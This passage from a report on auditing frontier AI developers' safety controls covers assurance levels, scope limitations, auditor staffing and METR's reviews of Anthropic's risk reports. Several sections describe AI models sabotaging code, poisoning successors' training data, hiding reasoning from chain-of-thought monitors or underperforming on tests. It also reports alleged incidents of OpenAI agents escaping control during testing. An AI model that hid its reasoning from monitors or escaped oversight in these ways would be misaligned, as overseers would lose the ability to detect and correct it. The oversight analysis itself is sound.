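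Other claims need less access. Minutes and the reports themselves may be enough for reasonable assurance that the board received a quarterly report on logging. METR used only procedural documents to review OpenAI's method for testing whether outsiders could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. Gomez and colleagues count this as a bounded form of assurance, since METR could judge whether the method was adequate without access to the weights. METR could not confirm from the documents that OpenAI had carried out the tests correctly.

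Auditors need less evidence to report a failure than to rule one out. One unlogged session refutes the claim that the company logged every session, but it isn't enough to estimate how many sessions the company missed.

### Writing a scope limitation into the conclusion

Suppose management refuses to hand over the scheduler's list because it would reveal work on unreleased models. This is a scope limitation, a restriction that keeps auditors from gathering the evidence they need. (A shortage of auditors can limit the evidence just as much.) Standard 13.3 requires the auditors to discuss the limitation with management and try to resolve it. If they can't, the chief audit executive must take it to the board. Under Standard 15.1, the final audit report must explain any scope limitation.

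Gomez and colleagues add that if a developer can't provide technical access even with safeguards, its auditors should explicitly give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusion. For the logging audit, they might write:

"Management did not give us the scheduler's records, so we could not test whether the logs were complete. We reviewed the system's design, interviewed six engineers and read 20 logs that the security team selected. Based on that work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that logging failed between January and June. We give no assurance that the company logged every session."

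This is much better than "Logging was effective, subject to the limitations in Appendix B", which most directors would remember as "logging was effective".

The IAASB is stricter with external practitioners. If they can't get enough evidence, they must qualify their conclusion (exclude the part they couldn't check), issue a disclaimer or withdraw. They may not turn a reasonable assurance engagement into a limited one just because evidence is missing. Otherwise, a company could get a gentler report by refusing access. An internal audit team that follows the advice from Gomez and colleagues could reduce this problem by stating in its conclusion that it had planned to give reasonable assurance and naming who withheld what. If management also refused the interviews and the documents, the auditors should issue a disclaimer.

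### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

No frontier AI developer appears to have published an internal audit of its safety controls. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest public examples, although METR is an outsider and mostly assessed Anthropic's arguments rather than testing its controls.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It considered nine routes to such an outcome, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning its successors' training data.

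METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic shared over about ten weeks. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind a ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold for autonomy. It could question staff in a shared Slack channel. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a capability and that no version had been caught deliberately doing badly on tests. Anthropic answered the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

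METR tried to check the answers independently. It asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer models. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of examples, but dropped the idea because the behaviours in them didn't closely match those Anthropic was monitoring for.

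In one answer, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. METR asked for more detail in five areas, including this one. Anthropic then investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The review caught this problem, but other checklist answers may also be wrong. An auditor with access to the training records could have checked them.

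METR rated the reasoning and the information behind each main claim as "sufficient", "non-critical" (at least one significant problem, but not one that threatens the key conclusion) or "critical". It rated nothing "critical". It agreed with most of the claims and "mostly" agreed with two: that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought the model could in theory be reasoning towards bad ends "instinctively", without writing anything down. It considered this unlikely, but said the possibility slightly reduced its confidence in the report's conclusion.

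METR states in its summary that "catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low", but elsewhere in the review it agrees that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 is "very low". A reviewer who uses a company's scale should use it consistently, because the difference between these levels matters. When Anthropic moved its estimate of a similar risk from very low to low in August 2026, The Next Web reported this as an increase.

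METR did not claim to follow an assurance standard. It stated its conclusion positively, as auditors do for reasonable assurance, but its evidence about Anthropic's controls was mostly documents and answers to questions. It had better evidence about the model's abilities, which it had measured itself. Its agreement therefore rested partly on Opus 4 being too weak to do much damage, a reason that would not apply to a more capable model. METR seems to have recognised the gap in its evidence about controls, since it advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. A company can't infer much from finding no incidents if it hasn't looked hard for them.

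Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. It made no changes.

### The reviews of 2026

A reviewer can reject an argument without seeing everything. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, using five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR was more critical in May, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk from models automating research.

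Auditors' access still varied widely in the autumn. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

The newest review, from 5 November, drew on far more evidence. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data, and METR interviewed staff and read a private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Rodriguez,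 in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes that threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one.

Access to the private report seems to have mattered a great deal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but a director who read only that statement would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

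Readers can check less of this review than METR could. A companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. His second reason is serious if faster progress is itself the danger. METR had at least kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know which findings they must take on trust.

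Anthropic has begun a separate arrangement with METR for embedded evaluation. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Evaluators with this access might be able to directly test whether a control such as logging works instead of asking.

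### AI Assurance Levels

AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), proposes a scale for outside audits. Unlike reasonable and limited assurance, the scale specifies how far auditors should allow for a company that is trying to deceive them. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from audits of limited duration at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4 that should hold up even against deception, and higher levels justify more confidence in the findings. The paper treats AAL-1 as the minimum for any frontier AI developer and recommends that those with the most advanced models reach AAL-2 soon. The higher levels need further technical work before auditors can use them.

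Auditors need more access at higher assurance levels because they can rely less on what the company tells them. In the logging audit, a team working near the bottom of the scale could accept the scheduler's list after some basic checks. At the top, it would have to consider the possibility that somebody had falsified both the list and the logs. It might then need to measure for itself what the computers were doing, continuously and with equipment the developer couldn't alter. METR's 2025 review, which relied on a checklist and one interview, would belong near the bottom.

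Most errors that internal auditors find will probably be honest mistakes, such as a forgotten launch script, and auditors don't need AAL-4 methods to find them. But a board that relies on a safeguard against catastrophe should know whether its auditors would have noticed a lie.

### Access and the risk of leaks

Giving more people access to a developer's secrets increases the risk that those secrets will be leaked or stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. It also limits what its own staff know, using six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level,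 only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers do something similar with their auditors. Under tiered access, general auditors would read policies and governance records on ordinary company systems, while technical specialists could examine weights, test results and security incidents in a clean room, a closed computing environment with no outside network connection. Auditors there can't copy text, attach a drive or capture the screen, and the system records what they do. For the most sensitive material, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, they would have to go to a secure room at the developer's headquarters. A developer can also limit how long access lasts and how many queries an auditor may make, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research inspect the hidden reasoning of its o3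 and o4-mini models.

These safeguards make it harder to justify a flat refusal, and many audits need less sensitive material than managers may fear. The logging audit needs a list of sessions, a way to match them with the logs, and the contents of perhaps a few hundred sessions, but not the weights.

A clean room has its own weaknesses. It can't stop an auditor from remembering what she read, and analysts who can't bring their own software may miss patterns. If the team under audit can see the record of the auditors' activity, it can work out what they suspect. The biggest weakness is that somebody has to decide what goes into the room. If the security team loads only the logs it wants the auditors to see, the sample will be biased, however secure the room is.

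In-house auditors can reduce this problem by extracting the records themselves. For the logging audit, the invented developer could have two of its own auditors pull the scheduler's list and read the sampled logs in a clean room. An outside specialist could choose the sampling method, watch the auditors run it, and see only the number of sessions without a complete log. The specialist could then tell the board whether the sample was fair, having learned almost nothing sensitive.

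## Planning and reporting to the board with too few auditors

The invented developer's audit plan requires 620 auditor-days in its first year, but the company has only three auditors, including the chief audit executive. Each works 200 days a year after leave and training, and on average they spend 70% of that time on audits. They spend the rest on planning, board papers, administration and checking whether managers have fixed earlier findings. The company therefore has 3 × 200 × 0.7 = 420 auditor-days available, 200 fewer than the plan requires.

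Each extra auditor would add 140 days, so a fourth would bring the total to 560. That would cover the five annual audits but not the audit of release decisions, so the team needs five people to finish the plan. The shortage will persist because the plan averages 620 days a year in the long run.

Counting total auditor days may understate the shortage. The Institute of Internal Auditors distinguishes between sufficient staff (enough people) and appropriate staff (the right mix of knowledge and skills). If only one of the three auditors can assess AI systems, the team has 140 specialist days a year, while the audits of capability evaluations and internal AI agents could need up to 290.

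### What Standards 8.2 and 4.1 require

Standard 8.2 requires the chief audit executive to judge whether the team has the resources to fulfil its mandate and complete its plan. If it doesn't, the executive must develop a strategy for getting more and tell the board what effects the shortage will have and how the team will deal with it. A team of three auditors can therefore leave some high-risk units unaudited and still conform to this standard, provided that the executive tells the board and tries to get more resources.

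The calculation above is a simple gap analysis, which compares what the plan needs with what the team has. Comparisons with other organisations' spending are less useful, because benchmarks can vary widely and an AI developer would struggle to find even one comparable team. IIA-Australia's *Resourcing Internal Audit* (2022) gives an anonymised example of a government agency that spent $3.8 million a year on internal audit. Depending on the benchmark, it should have spent between $3.2 million and $9.1 million.

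The Standards also describe "essential conditions", things the board and senior management need to do for internal audit to work. Under Standard 8.2, the board should work with senior management to provide enough resources, discuss with the chief audit executive at least once a year whether the team has enough people and skills, and consider the effect of any shortage. The Institute regards a quarterly discussion as leading practice. According to the IIA's *Conformance Readiness Assessment Tool* (2024), if directors or executives disagree with one of these conditions, the chief audit executive must explain, with examples, how its absence could affect the audit function. A board can still refuse to pay for more auditors, but it should at least know how the shortage could affect internal audit.

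Standard 4.1 covers the separate case in which auditors can't meet one of the Standards' own requirements. The IIA's *Two Way Mapping* describes resource limits as a common reason for this. The chief audit executive must then document and communicate the circumstance, the alternative actions, their impact and the rationale.

Suppose the invented developer's only AI specialist audits the monitoring of internal agents. The Standards require someone to confirm that her working papers support her findings, but nobody else on the team understands them well enough. The record might read:

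- **Circumstance:** No one on the team could competently review the specialist's work.
- **Alternative action:** An outside specialist with no stake in the monitoring system reviewed it before we issued the report.
- **Impact:** The report was three weeks late. The reviewer could not see the most sensitive logs, so nobody rechecked 40 of the 300 sessions in the sample.
- **Rationale:** Hiring a second specialist would have taken until next year, and the board needed the findings sooner.

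The 2017 edition gave auditors no such route to conformance once they had failed a single requirement. The new approach is more realistic for small teams, but a team could treat a permanent shortage as a series of exceptions. The Chartered IIA's *Small Internal Audit Functions Guidance and Tool Kit*, which is mainly for teams of three or fewer, recommends recording permanent non-conformance in the audit charter and temporary problems, with the steps to fix them, in the audit strategy.

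The same guidance suggests that a small team decide whether to conform with all of the Standards or "maybe 95% of them". A board should ask which Standards the team would not meet, because a few months' delay to the five-yearly outside assessment would do much less harm than failing to mention that nobody had audited the security of the model weights.

Once the board has this information, it must decide whether to pay for more auditors. If it won't, or if recruitment will take a year, it must decide which units can go without an audit and whether the company should carry on as usual in those areas. The chief audit executive can recommend answers, but it is not an auditor's job to accept a risk on the company's behalf.

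### Three ways to cut the plan

The invented developer has six safety audits due in year one, with risk scores that add up to 99. The table compares three ways to fit the work into 420 days.

| Plan | Days | Audits at planned depth | Share of total score | Unaudited units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | 420 | 4 of 6 | 69% | Model-weight security; suppliers' test environments |
| Every unit with an impact of 5 | 410 | 3 of 6 | 56% | Incident reporting; suppliers' test environments; release decisions |
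| All six, less deeply | 420 | 0 of 6 | 100%, at reduced depth | None |

The plan with the highest total score within the 420-day budget covers capability evaluations, agent monitoring, incident reporting and release decisions. It leaves out model-weight security because that audit takes 120 days and adds only 15 points, or eight days per point, the worst ratio of the six. A team that always maximised its score would tend to neglect whatever takes longest to audit. If the scores and the budget stayed the same, the team would leave out model-weight security again next year.

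This plan scores 68, one point more than the next-best plan, which would audit model-weight security and suppliers' test environments instead of agent monitoring and release decisions. Both plans include four audits and take 420 days. Raising the likelihood rating for model-weight security from 3 to 4 would reverse their order. The scores are too close to decide between the plans, so directors should see both.

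Auditing every unit with an impact of 5 means auditing capability evaluations, agent monitoring and model-weight security. This plan scores worse on both measures in the table, but it protects against the failures that could do the most harm. Its biggest weakness is that nobody audits incident reporting. If staff don't report incidents, or managers don't pass the reports on, the board may not learn that another control has failed.

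In the third plan, every audit gets about 68% of its intended time. Capability evaluations fall from 150 days to about 102, and model-weight security from 120 to about 81. The auditors could lose more than 32% of their evidence, because some of the work takes the same time however much they test. If they need 60 of the 140 days intended for the agent monitoring audit to learn the system and write the report, cutting the audit to 95 days would leave 35 days for testing instead of 80. Most of the conclusions would probably have to give limited rather than reasonable assurance.

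A brief look at every unit can still be useful in the first year, when nobody has audited any of them before. Auditors can discover in far fewer than 140 days that nobody reads the alerts from a monitoring system. But a brief look is less suitable for model-weight security, and directors might remember that the auditors had looked but forget how brief the look was.

For this developer, auditing the three units with an impact of 5 seems the best place to start. The board can then look for other ways to deal with the remaining three.

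### Why a percentage misleads the board

A chief audit executive might report that the team had completed 67% of its planned audits. A director who saw only that percentage could not tell which plan the team had followed. The highest-score plan, the plan that scores one point less, and a plan of only the four shortest audits would all produce the same figure. The plan of shortest audits would take 330 days and leave out capability evaluations and agent monitoring, the two units with the highest scores.

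Adding the scores to weight the audits has no clear meaning because the scores are ordinal, even though weighting seems fairer. With the invented dollar values from the planning example, the six units have a combined expected loss of $231 million a year. The highest-score plan covers $211 million of this and the impact-5 plan covers $210 million, or 91% each, so the 13-point gap between them in the table disappears. The plan that was one point behind covers only 56%. These dollar values are no more reliable than the scores, but they show how much the percentage depends on how it is calculated.

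Coverage percentages also don't reflect how thorough the audits were. A team that audits all six units superficially can report 100% coverage, and pressure to improve its figures could lead it to do that.

A completion rate can also mislead the board, depending on which plan it is measured against. Suppose the board approves the 410-day plan in January and the team completes all three audits. In December, the chief audit executive can truthfully report that the team completed 100% of the approved plan, although it did only half the audits that the risk assessment called for. The board should keep the 620-day plan on record as what the company needs, and compare each year's work with both plans.

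A percentage is still useful for spotting a trend, as long as it is calculated the same way each time. A fall from 85% to 60% should prompt questions. But the board also needs to know which units nobody audited and why.

### Relying on other teams' checks

The auditors don't have to do everything themselves. They can use an assurance map, a grid with risks down the side and providers of assurance across the top, to see what others already cover. The invented developer's map might show that its security team, an outside testing firm and a certification body all examine model-weight security, while nobody outside the incident team examines incident reporting. The auditors could then use some of the existing evidence on weight security and spend more time on incident reporting.

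Standard 9.5 allows this, but the chief audit executive must document the basis for relying on someone else's work and remains responsible for the conclusion. The Institute's guidance recommends considering:

- any conflicts of interest, and whether the provider disclosed them
- whom the provider reports to, and how that could affect its work
- whether its experience and qualifications are relevant
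- how carefully it planned, supervised, documented and reviewed the work
- whether its findings are reasonable and rest on sufficient, reliable and relevant evidence

The team that runs the developer's capability evaluations would do badly on the first two, because it would be judging its own work and reports to research management. The security team's tests of model-weight security are more promising if the testers didn't build the controls. But the testers still report to management, so the auditors should repeat some of the tests before relying on the rest.

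An outside evaluator may be more independent, but the auditors still need to check whether its results are out of date or rest on the company's own statements. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report rested partly on such statements. An internal auditor who cites a review like this as proof that the controls work is in effect relying on management.

Suppose an outside evaluator's work on capability evaluations meets these criteria. The auditors might then need 90 days instead of 150, which they would spend repeating some of the evaluator's tests and checking how the results reached the people who approve releases. The 60 days saved would cover the audit of release decisions.

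Schuett notes that many companies find it hard to coordinate assurance in this way, often because they have not clearly separated the three lines. Young AI developers may well have this problem. If the same person runs a control and monitors it for the risk team, the auditors have no independent check to rely on.

### Buying and borrowing auditors

A company can add audit days quickly by hiring outside specialists, if it can find them. The invented developer could pay a firm to do the 80-day audit of suppliers' test environments, which would cost $240,000 at an assumed $3,000 a day. Its own auditors would still need perhaps ten days to set the scope, arrange access and check the work, and the impact-5 plan has ten days left over.

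Borrowing employees from elsewhere in the company as "guest auditors" for a single audit is cheaper. An engineer from the security team, for example, might know enough to help audit capability evaluations. The Chartered IIA suggests that the unit under audit could also agree to supply some staff. For an AI developer, this seems risky for anything beyond routine help, such as finding records, because those employees would be helping to judge their own colleagues. The Chartered IIA says internal audit must lead and decide the scope when it works with a risk or compliance team.

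A small team can also spend less time on work other than audits. The Chartered IIA recommends a simple risk assessment, short reports, and oral presentations for less important subjects. If the invented team raised its share of time on audits from 70% to 80%, it would gain 60 days, enough for the audit of release decisions. But its audits would have less effect if it gained those days by no longer checking whether managers had fixed earlier findings.

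### Postponing audits

Postponing an audit only helps if the team will have more time later. The work planned for year two already requires 600 days, and the team will have only 420. Moving the audit of release decisions to year two would raise the requirement to 660 days.

Over two years, however, the team could rotate the audits it can't do annually. It could follow the highest-score plan in year one. In year two it could spend 390 days auditing capability evaluations again, along with model-weight security, suppliers' test environments and the staff reporting channel. Every high-risk unit would get at least one audit in two years. The board would have to accept one year without an audit of model-weight security and another without an audit of agent monitoring. A sensible rule for any reduced plan is that no high-risk unit goes without an audit two years in a row, whatever its score.

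Postponing an audit can also mean losing evidence. If the developer deletes its agent logs after 180 days, auditors who arrive a year late will have no logs from the first half of that year. When the board postpones an audit, it should ask managers to keep the records the auditors will need. Keeping records longer creates a privacy and security risk, so the request should cover specific records and have an end date.

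### Slowing the work until the audit is done

More auditors, outside help and borrowed staff increase the amount of auditing. The board could also reduce what needs auditing by limiting an activity until somebody independent has checked its controls. For example, it could suspend tests in suppliers' environments, prevent internal AI agents from gaining new permissions, or delay the next major release until the auditors have examined how the company approves releases.

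Standard 8.2 doesn't mention this option, and the auditors can't impose it themselves. It reduces the danger immediately, even if the audit never takes place. It also gives managers a reason to pay for more auditors, since a missing audit would delay their work.

The same incentive could pressure the auditors to hurry, or to overlook a problem that would prolong the delay. Slowing some activities could also make the company less safe. If the developer uses the suppliers' environments to test for dangerous cyber capabilities, suspending their use would leave it knowing less about its next model. The developer could instead allow only tests in which the model has no possible route to the internet, and have someone confirm this before each test.

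Other risks don't come from an activity the company can pause. For example, the model weights exist whether or not anyone audits their security, but the company could reduce the number of employees with access to them until the auditors arrive.

A limit on an activity makes most sense when a failure could be severe and hard to reverse, the audit is short, and the activity can wait. An audit of suppliers' test environments that takes 80 auditor-days is fairly short, since four auditors could finish it in about a month. Banning new agent permissions for a year because the company won't hire a fourth auditor would be much harder to defend, since the auditor would almost certainly cost less than the ban.

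### A combined plan

The invented developer could combine several of these remedies in year one:

| Unit | What happens | In-house days |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Audit that relies partly on an outside evaluator | 90 |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | Full audit | 140 |
| Model-weight security | Full audit | 120 |
| Release decisions | Full audit | 60 |
| Suppliers' test environments | Outside firm audits for 80 days; tests restricted until it finishes | 10 |
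| Incident reporting | Postponed to year two; managers keep the records | 0 |
| Total | | 420 |

This plan covers five of the six units and audits all three that have an impact of 5. However, incident reporting still goes without an audit, and the plan has no reserve for urgent requests. Setting aside 10% would take 42 days, so the team would have to shrink or drop another audit. The board might reasonably decide that hiring a fourth auditor is simpler.

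### What an audit changes

When auditors skip a unit, the board loses information, and the unit may lose improvements that the audit would have prompted. *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) compared business units that had an internal audit with similar units in the same company that had none. Managers of the audited units reported a larger fall in risk and a larger improvement in performance. Comparing units within one company helps rule out explanations such as a new chief executive or a bad year for the industry, which would affect both groups.

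The evidence is weaker than it may sound because it rests on the managers' own opinions. A manager who has just spent two months fixing the auditors' findings has good reason to believe, and to say, that the risk has fallen. Auditors also tend to choose units that look troubled, and some of those would have improved anyway. Matching each unit with a similar one reduces this problem but may not remove it. Ordinary business risks are also very different from the risk that a model helps somebody build a weapon.

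Carcello and colleagues found greater reductions in risk at companies that had commissioned a quality review of their internal audit function, and at those that used it as a training ground for future managers. The second result might encourage a developer to fill audit vacancies by rotating promising staff through the function. However, *Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting*, which examined how more frequent auditing affects the perceived likelihood that managers will manipulate reported earnings, found that likelihood to be lower when internal audit was not a management training ground. Both results could be right, since future managers may be good at getting changes made but reluctant to accuse people they hope to work for.

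The wider research is also mixed. *What is the value of internal auditing?*, by Eulerich and Eulerich, reviews studies that link internal audit to better internal controls and less earnings manipulation. It also cites work that finds internal auditors falling short in overseeing governance, and contradictory results on whether internal audit reduces the cost of external audit. Marc Eulerich worked on both this review and the Carcello study, so the two are not entirely independent.

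This research makes it plausible that skipping an audit leaves a unit somewhat riskier. It doesn't show how much riskier the invented developer's model weights would be after a year without an audit, so a chief audit executive who gave the board a figure would be guessing.

### What the board paper should contain

The chief audit executive has to put all this into a paper that directors can read before a meeting. Some of the contents follow from Standards 4.1, 8.2, 9.4 and 9.5, and the rest would help the board decide. The paper should include:

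- the days and skills that the full plan needs, what the team has, and how the chief audit executive calculated both
- the name of every unit that will get no audit or a shallower one, with its impact rating, the date of its last audit and the reason for the cut
- what the board will not know about each of those units as a result
- any work by others that the auditors will rely on, and how it did on the tests for reliance
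- any limits that management has placed on the auditors' scope or access
- any requirement of the Standards that the team can't meet, with the four-part record
- the audits the team would do next if it had more people, in order, with the days each would take
- the options for closing the gap, their costs and the chief audit executive's recommendation
- any limits on the company's activities that should apply until an audit is complete
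- the decisions the board needs to make, and when it will review them

The list of next audits is particularly useful because it shows directors what more funding would buy. IIA-Australia similarly advises identifying the top five risks that internal audit may be unable to cover. A developer with only three unaudited units should name all three.

For the combined plan, a poor paper would state that the team expected to cover 83% of its planned units. A better one would include an entry like this:

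"We will not audit incident reporting this year, and nobody has audited it before. We therefore can't tell you whether staff report serious incidents or whether those reports reach you. The risk team ran two drills in the spring, but we have not tested the results of those drills. An audit would take 70 days. If you approve a fourth auditor now, we could probably start in September. Otherwise we propose to start next March, and we ask you to require managers to keep all incident records until we finish."

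Senior management should see the paper first to correct errors and add its view. If senior management and the chief audit executive disagree about an audit's scope in a way that could keep the auditors from doing their job, Standard 8.1 requires the chief audit executive to give the board the facts so that the directors can decide whether to intervene.

The paper should reach the board in the autumn, before the board sets the next year's budget, so that directors can still pay for an audit that would otherwise be dropped. By the following December, they can only note that it didn't happen. If the team loses an auditor halfway through the year, the chief audit executive shouldn't wait for the next scheduled meeting to tell the board. When a change can't wait for a formal discussion, the Institute's guidance advises informing the board immediately and getting its approval as soon as possible.

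## Telling the public that assurance is reduced

The Standards do not require a company to publish what its internal auditors tell the board. If the invented developer's auditors never examine incident reporting, its directors will know, but people outside the company will know only if the board tells them, even though a failed safeguard could harm them too.

### For and against publishing coverage

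A board can save money by accepting a risk that falls mostly on other people. Directors who leave a safeguard against biological weapons unaudited because they won't pay for a fourth auditor are giving up assurance on the public's behalf. If they have to publish that decision, outsiders can at least object. Outsiders can also better judge how far to rely on the company's other documents. For example, a low incident count in a risk report is weak evidence of safety if nobody has checked whether staff report incidents.

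Outside evaluators have the same problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that METR's team of six at Anthropic will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Some things will go unreviewed, and he says press releases never mention them. A published list of unaudited areas would give the public that information.

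One argument against publishing is that announcing that nobody has audited a developer's controls on model weights could encourage a thief, or a dishonest employee who wondered whether anyone checks the access records. But an unaudited control may work well, and an attacker would still have to find a flaw in it. The developer could also describe a sensitive gap in general terms, as "one security control", and name the control once the audit is finished. It would need to set a deadline for naming it, or the control could stay unnamed for years.

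Trade secrets are a weaker reason for silence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or includes commercially sensitive details, such as those about computing power and training. A list of completed audits contains hardly any of this. A competitor would gain almost nothing by learning that auditors spent 120 days on model-weight security.

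Auditors who expect the public to read every finding may also soften their wording, and managers may stop confiding in them. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged a similar pressure when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that they worried a harsh report could deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Internal auditors don't need an invitation, but they do need colleagues to speak openly. A developer could protect most of that openness by publishing the areas the auditors covered and their overall conclusions, while keeping the detailed findings with the board.

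The objection that honest companies will suffer for their honesty is harder to answer. A developer that admits it audited five areas out of six may look worse than a competitor that audited none and publishes nothing. Opposing lawyers could also quote the admission in court. A mandatory common format would largely solve this, but until one exists, the first developer to disclose takes a risk. Publishing audit coverage still seems right, because it requires a developer to reveal so little. The case for publishing full audit reports is much weaker.

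### The four forms of audit opinion

External auditors of company accounts already have a standard way to tell the public what they could and couldn't confirm. The IAASB's auditing standards provide for four forms of opinion.

Suppose a developer claims that it followed its safety framework throughout 2027, and outside auditors examine that claim in the same way. In an unmodified, or "clean", opinion, they would conclude that the claim is correct in all material respects, meaning those important enough to affect a reader's decisions. In a qualified opinion, they would accept the claim except for a specified part, perhaps because they found that the developer had skipped a required test after three updates, or because a supplier had refused to hand over its records.

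The auditors would issue an adverse opinion if they concluded that the failures were so widespread that the claim as a whole was wrong. They would issue a disclaimer of opinion if they didn't have enough evidence to reach any opinion, as auditors have done for many English councils.

The choice depends on what kind of problem the auditors have and how far it spreads:

| Problem | Material but confined to one part | Material and pervasive |
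|---|---|---|
| The auditors found that the claim is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditors couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Safety auditors should borrow the distinction between the two rows. A disclaimer on incident reporting would mean that nobody knows whether the reporting works, which is different from knowing that it doesn't. Financial auditors must also explain the reason for a modified opinion directly after the opinion, where a reader is unlikely to miss it, and safety auditors could easily do the same.

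Incident reporting is only one of the invented developer's eight auditable units, but a problem there could be pervasive because it could hide failures in the others. Auditors who tested model-weight security directly could still give a conclusion about it, but they would have trouble giving one about the developer's safety controls as a whole.

Other parts of the system don't transfer well. Companies prepare their accounts under detailed common rules, but each developer writes its own safety framework, so a clean opinion on a weak framework might provide little assurance. Financial auditors often start from a figure such as 5% of profit when deciding how large an error must be to count as material, but no similar figure exists for judging a failure in a control that might prevent a pandemic.

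A financial auditor can't ignore the problematic half of the accounts and give a clean opinion on the whole. Management's budget helps shape an internal audit team's plan, so the team could publish favourable conclusions on five areas without mentioning the sixth. A safety audit statement should therefore list every unit in the audit universe, give a separate conclusion for each one the auditors examined, and disclaim an overall opinion if the gaps are serious enough.

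### What the law adds

SB 53 does not require developers to publish their audit coverage, but it prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage that risk, or how they have implemented or complied with their safety frameworks. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

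The exception makes the auditors' report to the board important. A chief executive who announces that the company follows its framework may be wrong but reasonable. She would find it harder to argue that her statement was reasonable if her auditors had told her a month earlier that they couldn't confirm the company was following the framework.

SB 53 also penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. A developer that completes five of six promised audits has broken its framework, unlike one that promised none. As a side effect, lawyers may advise developers to promise as little as possible.

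New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, which should make false claims of compliance easier to catch.

Older, more general laws may matter as much. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state could still raise SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws.

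The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

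No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. If the case reaches judgment, it could help settle how much checking a company must do before describing its oversight as constant.

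Developers that sell shares also have to consider investors. The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, prohibits both false statements about material facts and half-truths, meaning statements that mislead because of what they leave out. It applies to private share sales as well as public ones. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule that covers statements.

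The law is stricter about the registration document for a public share offering, such as the one Anthropic filed in October. Investors can sue if it omits material facts that securities rules require, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

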